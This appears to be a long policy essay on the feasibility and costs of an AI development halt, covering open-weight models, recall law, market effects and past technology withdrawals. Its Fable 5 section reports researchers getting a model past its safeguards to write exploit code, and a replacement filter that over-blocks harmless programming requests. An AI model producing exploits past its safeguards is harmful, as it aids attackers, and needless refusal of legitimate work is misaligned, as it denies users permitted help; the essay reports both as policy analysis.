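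The true gap may be even wider. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong essay, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testing could overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

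AISI measured only the ability to attack computer systems. In July 2026 it published results from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

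AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result is better evidence of how the models compare than of what either could do to a well-protected company.

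Later tests don't clearly show the gap closing. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index, though the two organisations' figures aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but remained far behind the leading American models.

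### The level a halt could not go below

A halt could stop both open and closed models from improving, but it could not remove the capabilities of open-weight models already published. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scored 150, and the difference is well within the margin of error. A halt in May 2026 could have prevented anything better than the closed models of that month, but a model at about GPT-5's level would have remained available.

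That minimum rises the longer governments wait. If open models stay four to seven months behind, weights as capable as the best closed models of early December 2026 will be public between April and July 2027. This projection is rough. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

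A ban on training alone would not stop the capability of open-weight models from rising, because companies could still publish models they had already trained. On the first day of a halt, a company could release the weights of its best closed model and raise that capability by several months' progress. A moratorium would therefore also have to forbid the publication of existing closed models above some level of capability.

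Theft could have the same effect. Training a frontier model leaves copies of the weights on many chips, as well as saved earlier versions, and all of these have to be guarded. Barnett adds that a developer might secretly extract weights from its own secured hardware, which it could do more easily than an outsider. If only a small group had the stolen weights, the authorities might be able to stop the spread, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Theft would also be more valuable during a freeze. A stolen model is normally out of date within a year, but it would remain among the best in the world if nobody could train a better one.

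### What the law can still do

Governments can make a published model harder to obtain and sell by ordering websites to remove the files, forbidding cloud companies to run the model for customers, and banning products built on it. Orders to cloud companies would probably be most effective, because few users of a one-terabyte model own the servers to run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Such measures would mainly affect law-abiding businesses. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service with its own servers could keep using the model.

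So far governments have concentrated on future releases. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that could require a licence to send the weights of its most advanced models abroad. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists criteria that include 10²⁶ FLOP of training, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. The draft would reportedly exempt weights that are already public. The computing threshold alone would cover few of China's current open models, though the ranking could cover more. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

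Zhou's (2026) newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* describes limits on government purchases, but no US ban on these models as a group as of mid-October. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House would prefer to ban particular models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the government's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly excludes open ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes a ban but calls for an end to that exemption. A review before release is a government's last chance to prevent a dangerous open model from spreading.

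The European Union's AI Act includes an explicit recall power. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promised safeguards binding. Although the measure is formally a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

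The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning the products built around models. Withdrawal means preventing a product still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get the product back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A company that serves a closed model could do either by switching off access in Europe.

The provider of an open-weight model could delete the files from its own pages, end any paid service and ask users to stop. National authorities could order businesses in the EU to withdraw risky products that contain the model. But the provider cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer, and the Commission has no authority over a server in Brazil. The Commission would also have trouble collecting a fine from a foreign developer with no staff or sales in Europe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on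 open-weight AI, concludes that current rules are not equipped for the risks of models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

### Do open weights make a halt pointless?

One view is that a halt would achieve little because people could get much the same capabilities from open models. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. This is a serious objection to withdrawing a closed model when an open one is nearly as good, and to a halt meant to end the harm that present models can do. A ban on training would leave existing abilities in place. Epoch AI reported in October, for example, that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost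 of roughly $1,000 each.

Supporters of a halt can accept all this if their aim is to prevent more capable models. Barnett, who works at MIRI, would let people keep running existing systems because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. In his view, open weights set a minimum level of capability, and a halt would keep the world from moving far above it. The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 lend this view some support, since the best closed models can do things that no open-weight model can. If those differences in capability matter for safety, then preventing further advances matters too.

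This second view is more convincing for a halt on future models, but it depends on the published models being safe enough to leave in circulation. Fine-tuning can make a harmless model dangerous, as Barnett and Scher warned. Barnett also thinks a model capable of causing a catastrophe would very likely run on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. If a developer published such a model, governments could contain it only by controlling small clusters as well as large data centres, and the rollback objection would be largely right. If open models remain as close behind closed ones as AISI estimates, a government that first noticed the ability to cause a catastrophe in a closed model would have about four to seven months to stop anyone from publishing an open model with the same ability.

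## What would a halt cost those who already depend on AI?

In a halt, a translator who uses Claude every day could lose the model she has now or the better one she expects next year. Which she loses depends on the kind of halt, though opponents of a moratorium often add the two losses together. A freeze would take away only the future model, provided inspectors could confirm what the chips were doing. Withdrawing one model would take away what its users have now, but only until they found another. A rollback would take away both the current and future models, with no equally good replacement available.

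| | Services in use | Expected improvement | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Continue, but slowly become outdated | Lost or delayed | Shares and loans that depend on growth lose value |
| Withdrawal | One model's users have to switch | Continues elsewhere | One company loses revenue |
| Rollback | Many users lose services, with no equal substitute | Lost, along with some past improvement | Owners also write off models or hardware |

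Software built around one AI model has to be tested again when the model is replaced, even by an equally good one, because two models of similar ability can fail at different tasks. A company that had built software around Fable 5, for example, would have had to do this testing when Anthropic took the model offline in June 2026. If governments rolled every model back to the level of 2024, that company would have to hire people to do the work its software had been doing, or give that work up.

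### How far people depend on AI now

OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users. In July 2026, 22 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August that 37 per cent of the firms it surveyed reported that AI had some effect on their earnings.

None of these figures measures dependence. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a week is a weekly user, and so is a programmer who works with it all day. The Census figure counts a firm the same way whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. McKinsey's figure may understate the benefit, since a company can save its staff time without earning more. But it suggests that most companies could lose their AI tools today without much change in their profits.

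Spending is better evidence, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't value. Anthropic published its finances in October, before a planned share listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Much of this growth came from existing customers. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900 on average.

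Some of this spending reflects fashion. In *The Chips Are Down*, a short talk on a fall in technology shares, the economist Paul Krugman says that many companies had judged their staff by how much they used AI, whether or not the staff found it useful. When AI companies raised their prices, the same employers suddenly told staff to economise. Businesses that can cut their use that quickly do not yet depend on AI.

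### How much computing power would need a new use

If training stopped, the chips used for it would need another use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27 per cent, and serving free users took at most $640 million. For OpenAI, the 2025 estimate of 44 per cent for inference leaves 56 per cent for everything else.

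Epoch AI's estimate that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power allows a rough upper limit for the industry. If they used half, and spent it as Anthropic does, then

0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33,

or a third of the world's AI chips, would need a new use. With OpenAI's split the answer is 28 per cent. The true share is probably lower, because a freeze would not forbid safety research or all of a company's internal use of its models. But smaller companies train models too, and a limit as low as the MIRI draft's would stop some of them.

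A third is a lot of hardware, but other users might absorb it fairly soon. They would have to increase their use by half, which would take seven months if demand doubles every year. Anthropic says its customers already want more computing power than it can supply. If it used all of its chips for paying and free users, it could serve them about three times as much as it does now. Cloud companies also expect to use most of their chips to serve users eventually. Amazon's Peter DeSantis told a conference in September that "the majority of compute is going to be serving inference" (quoted in Albertson 2026, *Full speed ahead*).

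But the freed chips would compete with new ones that companies have already ordered. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, calculates that the data centres now planned can pay for themselves only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years. This assumes that inference becomes 30 per cent more efficient each year. If it improved by only 15 per cent, demand would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year, because each token would need more hardware.

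A halt could hurt the owners of new data centres, because demand would probably grow more slowly without better models. It could also help them if it restricted research into efficiency, because meeting the same demand would then take more chips. The harm seems likely to be larger than the benefit, since much of the recent growth in demand came from models that could do things earlier ones could not.

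Owners of older chips have less to fear. Matsuoka estimates that a company that has paid off its H100s can run them for about a third of what a newcomer would spend to buy and run new hardware in 2026. The company could cut its prices below the newcomer's costs and still make money.

### Why shares and loans could fall while services kept running

Investors pay for the profits they expect, and most of those may lie years ahead. If a company's yearly profit P grows steadily at a rate g, and its investors want a return of r, the company is worth

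P ÷ (r − g).

A company that makes $10 billion a year in profit, and whose investors require a 10 per cent return, is worth $250 billion if they expect profit to grow by 6 per cent a year. If they stop expecting growth, its value falls by 60 per cent to $100 billion, even if it keeps all its customers.

AI companies are unusually exposed to a halt. Ahead of its planned listing, Anthropic was reportedly valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or 33 to 43 times its annual revenue of about $46 billion at the second-quarter pace. Investors at that price are paying mostly for profits that Anthropic has yet to earn.

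Stopping research might not make Anthropic richer, even though it keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, because it has promised to buy far more computing power than it uses now. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports commitments of more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, many portions of which can't be cancelled or must be paid for regardless of use. A New York Times tally, which includes conditional agreements, comes to as much as $807 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the hardware arrived, more than twice Anthropic's current revenue.

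If a freeze held revenue at $46 billion, Anthropic would be short by at least $57 billion a year. It had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it could last a little over two years even if it had no other expenses. Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders, and it has promised each of them more than $100 billion for cloud computing. If Anthropic couldn't pay, they would also lose both a customer and much of their investment.

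The cloud companies are investing even more. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend at least $640 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By October they had raised that forecast to between $720 billion and $740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

They increasingly borrow to do it. The four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America thinks such companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they would have available.

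Markets have already proved sensitive to slower growth, even with no government-ordered halt and every service running. In October 2026 an index of 50 AI companies fell by as much as 10 per cent, partly because investors feared that revenue growth might slow from "spectacular to simply great", as Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh's AI optimism put him in a corner* puts it. Lenders demanded much higher interest from CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value when they published their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

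### An estimate of the fall

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who owns AI-related shares, tried to estimate the financial cost of a halt in *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026). He modelled a two-year international pause starting in 2028, assuming that spending on training would fall by 90 per cent and that AI would improve at a fifth of its normal pace.

| Sector | Immediate fall in value | Fall after one year |
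|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Other large US companies | 12% | 1% |
| All of these | 28% | 18% |

In the same model, the AI industry's revenue falls by only 2 per cent in the first year of the pause, from $930 billion to $911 billion, then grows by a third in the second year, while the pause is still in force. Almost all of the fall in share prices therefore comes from investors' lower expectations for the future.

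Those expectations are extreme. In the model, economic growth without a pause rises to 30 per cent a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaches $200 trillion, far more than the world produces now. The author says he is modelling what markets would believe in 2028, not making his own forecast. If investors never believe anything like this, a halt would do less damage.

In the model, the length of the pause hardly affects the fall in shares, which is 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent for a four-year pause. One reason is that the author expects regulation to halve the pace of progress after the pause ends. If a pause only delayed his no-pause path by two years, AI revenue would be about $101 trillion in 2040, but his model gives $26 trillion. Governments might limit the fall in shares by saying credibly when and how development would resume.

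### Would the economy crash?

According to Nautilus, Fithian and Holliday think a hardwired pause would not crash the US economy. Their Mint article with Eichengreen, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, gives the main reason, that countries could keep getting the economic benefits of inference. Their plan would also keep chip factories busy making replacements. This answers the fear that people would lose their AI services, but it is less informative about the effects on investment and savings.

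Some supporters of a halt are less confident. *We need a hardware moratorium now* predicts "a severe correction and likely recession", though a survivable one. It says AI investment provided 20 to 40 per cent of US economic growth in 2025.

A fall in that investment would do less damage in the United States than its size suggests, because much of the money goes abroad. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, and although American companies design most of them, factories in Asia make most of them. If a company cancels a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported equipment, American output falls by about $4 billion. For this reason Krugman, in *When the Chips Are Down*, did not expect a US recession even as investors seemed to lose faith in AI. South Korea, which produces much of the world's memory, would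 be hit harder.

The four companies' spending of about $730 billion is a little over 2 per cent of US output. If they halved it, and half of the cut fell on imports, the direct loss would be roughly 0.6 per cent of output, which would hurt but would not be a crash.

The larger danger is that people would spend less as their savings lost value. In Bayesian Investor's model, the fall in share prices wipes out $20 trillion. If shareholders spent three cents less for each dollar they lost, spending would drop by $600 billion, or nearly 2 per cent of US output, although some of those shareholders live outside the US. Together with the cut in investment, that could cause a recession. The claim that the economy would not crash is therefore plausible only if markets fall much less than this, or if governments and central banks respond effectively.

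Critics of a halt have produced few figures for the benefits it would delay. In 2023, Brookings named better education and wider access to legal services as benefits, but gave no estimate. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author has not seen great analysis of the question, and lists what could still improve if the models were frozen, including the software around them and how companies organise their work.

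Estimates of the effect on growth vary widely. In a discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another essay on that forum, one view is that stopping AI would shut off "nearly all growth". A commenter replies that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5 per cent a year as people adapted the technology to robots and other uses. Neither estimate comes from a published model, and 5 per cent growth would be remarkable for a rich country.

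Much of the cost of a halt comes after it ends. Suppose each year of progress adds $100 billion to the yearly benefit from AI. A two-year halt then costs $100 billion in its first year and $200 billion in its second. If progress resumes at the old pace, the world remains two years behind and loses another $200 billion every year until the technology stops improving. Some losses are also permanent, because a drug that arrives two years late can't help a patient who died during the halt.

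The main disagreement is over how large that yearly gain would be. McKinsey's finding supports the case for the hardwired pause, since companies that have yet to profit from present models could still learn to. Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in revenue supports the critics, since customers spent far more as the models improved. Both sides can be right, because a freeze could leave years of useful work in adapting today's models and still cost a great deal.

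### Who would gain and who would lose

The shareholders and staff of AI companies, chipmakers and data-centre builders would lose the most, along with the lenders who finance those companies. People who use AI at work would lose much less, at least for the first few years.

A halt would benefit buyers of ordinary computers. AI chips need so much memory that manufacturers have less capacity left for other devices, and US prices for personal computers and related equipment rose by 9.7 per cent in a year. Mint's article on the Federal Reserve argues that a slowdown in AI would ease this without harming most Americans. Workers who expect a better model to take their job would gain time, as would companies slow to adopt new tools.

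The effect of a halt on the developers of today's best models is harder to predict. Whether a freeze would make them monopolists, as the hardwired pause paper warns, depends on where governments set the limit. The 2023 letter would have let rivals train models as good as GPT-4, so OpenAI's lead would have shrunk. Under the MIRI draft's much lower limit, the owners of today's leading models would keep their lead for longer. Even then, open-weight models would hold prices down. Matsuoka reports that GLM-5.2 competes with the leading closed models on programming tests at about a sixth of the price.

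Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports that critics in the industry and the White House regard Anthropic's warnings as a way to slow its rivals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June report appeared days after the company reportedly filed for its share listing at a valuation near $1 trillion.

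A frontier AI company could profit from rules that slowed its competitors more than itself, but a halt for everyone would be an expensive way to protect its position. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A halt would end that plan and leave Anthropic with the bills for computing power it had ordered in expectation of growth. In Bayesian Investor's model, frontier companies lose a larger share of their value than anyone else.

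### Resistance to a halt

The losses would fall heavily on a few rich companies, which know what they stand to lose and can pay for lobbying. The possible gains, such as cheaper computers or a lower risk of catastrophe, are spread over everyone. This imbalance usually favours the companies. But two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Public support for a halt might weaken if it cut the value of people's pensions. Bayesian Investor expects the economic damage to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, and fear of job losses to create pressure to strengthen it.

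Public anger could also produce a measure that does much of the harm of a halt without stopping development. The think tank IFP warns that a backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned policies such as broad bans on new data centres. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a bill proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States. That would strand much of the planned investment. Unless lawmakers also restricted training, companies could still use their existing chips to build better models, leaving fewer chips to serve customers.

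Delay makes the financial problem harder. If the large cloud companies spend over $1 trillion in 2027, much of it borrowed, a halt in 2028 would threaten far more debt than a halt now. A government could reduce resistance by announcing the rules before companies sign contracts for the next round of data centres, or by compensating them, as some governments have done when closing other industries. Matsuoka considers the data centres due in 2028 and 2029 the most exposed to a fall in demand, and companies are now making the final decisions to build them.

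## What did it take to withdraw civilian technology already in use?

Governments have paid to withdraw civilian technologies from use. Rich countries helped poorer ones stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the United States is paying small telecoms companies to remove Chinese equipment. AI has a much shorter record, but companies and governments have withdrawn several models that people were using.

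### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1980s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. They also drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, at first required countries only to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes how governments changed the goal in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000. They later brought the date forward. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* gives the final deadlines for CFCs as the end of 1995 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones.

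The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. It therefore limited the supply of new chemicals but not the use of those already in people's machines. A family with a CFC refrigerator in 1995 could keep it until it broke, and a mechanic could top it up with recycled or stockpiled gas. People replaced the old equipment about as fast as they normally replace appliances, and it continued to leak until then.

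World consumption of CFCs fell 85 per cent, from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 in 1996, according to the Union of International Associations' *Global strategies*. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) puts the fall for all ozone-depleting substances at about 98 per cent by 2011 and reports that most countries met most of their targets well ahead of schedule.

Poorer countries had been reluctant to join because their use of these chemicals was growing with their economies. The treaty gave them a grace period, so most of them did not have to freeze CFC consumption until July 1999. The Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in June 1990, pays for them to convert factories, train technicians and run national ozone offices. Countries qualify if they use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person per year. UNDP (2014) counts 146 of the treaty's 191 members at the time as eligible.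 The fund received roughly $4 billion in its first three decades. The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them, which stopped manufacturers from moving production there.

The phase-out had exceptions. Governments could ask for permission to keep making CFCs for essential uses, most famously asthma inhalers. Farmers could get exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide where they had no workable alternative.

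The most serious known violation came to light in 2018, when scientists who sample the air at remote stations reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Yet countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Later measurements traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

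Inspectors checking an AI halt would have no equivalent of those air samples, because a training run leaves no trace that someone on another continent can measure. They would also have much less time. Factories made CFC-11 illegally for about six years before anyone outside noticed, whereas 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States took a harsher approach to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Lawmakers feared that China could use it for spying, which both companies deny. Waiting for the equipment to wear out would have left the supposed danger in place for years, so in 2020 Congress passed a law creating a programme to pay smaller carriers to remove, replace and dispose of it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, runs the programme, usually known as "rip and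 replace".

Carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Congress had provided $1.9 billion, or 38 per cent. Many carriers started work but could not afford to finish it, and the FCC repeatedly extended their one-year deadlines. Congress did not close the $3.08 billion gap until December 2024, when it allowed the FCC to borrow from the Treasury. The FCC then gave most carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish.

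Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) notes that by mid-June 2026 carriers had certified the work complete in 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in December 2025. The extra money evidently helped, but problems remained. About 35 per cent of the carriers that sent the FCC a progress report in the spring had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share of six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* mentions an Alaskan carrier that could not reach some of its sites in winter and spring, and another that found a migratory bird's nest on a tower.

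The FCC continued to grant extensions in September, when it gave four carriers more time, one of them until March 2027 (Neenan 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). It approved another 14 requests in October (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*). Level 3, a larger company that the FCC had first turned down for lack of money, has until May 2027 and will get back only about 30 per cent of its estimated costs.

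Removing AI chips would be easier in one respect, because five companies own most of them and keep them in large data centres with good roads. But replacing the world's late-2025 stock would cost around $600 billion, about 120 times as much as the whole rip-and-replace programme. Carriers had to wait for deliveries even though they could buy substitutes from established manufacturers such as Ericsson, whereas nobody yet makes inference-only chips designed to satisfy a foreign inspector.

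### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o

A company can withdraw an AI model much faster when the model runs on its own servers or those of its cloud partners. The US order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for everyone. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

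The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways round their safeguards, and computing power for official tests.

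The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days because customers had to wait until 1 July. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June.

OpenAI voluntarily withdrew a model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the previous default, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to treat it as a companion. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after most users had moved to newer ones.

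OpenAI could easily reverse its decision to withdraw an old model because it had kept the weights and restoring the model did not affect its plans. Under a rollback, a government would have to refuse similar requests from users of every model it had withdrawn, who would probably protest more strongly because no better model would be available.

### Claude in the US government

The Pentagon needed far longer to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to phase them out. The formal order in March required the department to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work, according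 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI tools, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He also said that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several said it was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had publicly defended the ban and had reason to make the change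 sound easy, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors who had worked with the tools.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such models "are not just plug and play". The department already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so a lack of rival models can't explain why it took seven months. It probably took that long because staff had to rebuild and test the software that used Claude. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, so by his account the replacements were at least as good.

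Courts complicated the withdrawal. In August a federal judge in California called one of the Pentagon's two legal grounds for the ban "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other ground, two to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* describes the result as mixed. Anthropic won its case against the broader federal restrictions, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

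Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. A company facing a national halt could bring the same kind of challenge, with far more money at stake than one customer's contracts.

### What made a withdrawal quick or slow

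| Case | Substitute | What happened to the installed base | Could one party act alone? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Industry developed most of them during the phase-out | Equipment ran until it wore out | No, because emissions anywhere damage the ozone layer | 8 years in rich countries, about 23 in poorer ones |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | Other manufacturers' equipment | Carriers had to remove it | Yes, within the United States | More than six years, and unfinished |
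| Fable 5 | Older and rival models | Anthropic cut off access | Yes, the US government through one company | Same day; reversed after 18 days |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5, which many users disliked | OpenAI cut off access in ChatGPT | Yes, OpenAI | Same day; reversed within days, then final six months later |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Rival models | Staff and contractors removed it from their systems | Yes, the Pentagon as the customer | About seven months |

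In each of the quicker withdrawals, one party was in charge and a substitute was ready. The aims were also modest. The Pentagon, for example, wanted Claude out of its own systems but did not object to a bank using it. None of the three AI cases reduced what AI could do worldwide, so they are evidence about withdrawing a model but offer little evidence about rolling back AI capabilities overall.

A moratorium has an aim more like the Montreal Protocol's, because a dangerous model could do harm whichever country built it. That makes the treaty's leniency towards old equipment encouraging for supporters of a freeze. Governments achieved a near-total phase-out without confiscating anyone's refrigerator, and their fund for the developing world received less in three decades than the estimated cost of replacing Chinese equipment in small American networks. (The comparison flatters the treaty somewhat,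 since companies and consumers in rich countries paid their own costs and a dollar bought more in 1991.)

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could control the few factories that made CFCs and ignore hundreds of millions of appliances, because a refrigerator can't make CFCs. An AI chip, however, can both run an existing model and help train a forbidden one. Governments that followed the Montreal approach could leave the chips in service, but they would have to monitor their use. The installed base also wouldn't shrink by itself in the same way. Chips eventually fail, but a model's weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

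### Can an older model be the substitute?

Sceptics of a halt argue that nobody has effectively banned a powerful and profitable technology in modern times. Supporters often cite CFCs as a counterexample, and the sceptics reply that CFCs, unlike frontier AI, had substitutes.

That reply makes the phase-out look easier than it was. In 1987 manufacturers had no commercial replacement for CFCs in several important uses, and the prospect of a ban gave them a reason to develop some. The Union of International Associations lists the development of alternatives at acceptable cost among the reasons the treaty succeeded. A halt on general-purpose models might likewise push developers towards narrower systems for medicine or engineering. But chemists in 1987 knew what properties a new coolant needed, and it is much less certain that a collection of narrow systems could do everything a general model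 does.

People would keep today's models under a freeze, so those models wouldn't need a substitute. But there would be no substitute for the better models that would otherwise have come later. The CFC case offers little guidance on this, because the treaty took away something people already had and replaced it with something that did the same job.

If a government withdrew a recent model, users could go back to the previous one. Many of Fable 5's customers could do so in June. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that Anthropic's other models were still available. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic passes it to the older Opus 4.8. A model that is a few months behind seems a tolerable substitute for most work, since the same customers were recently using it.

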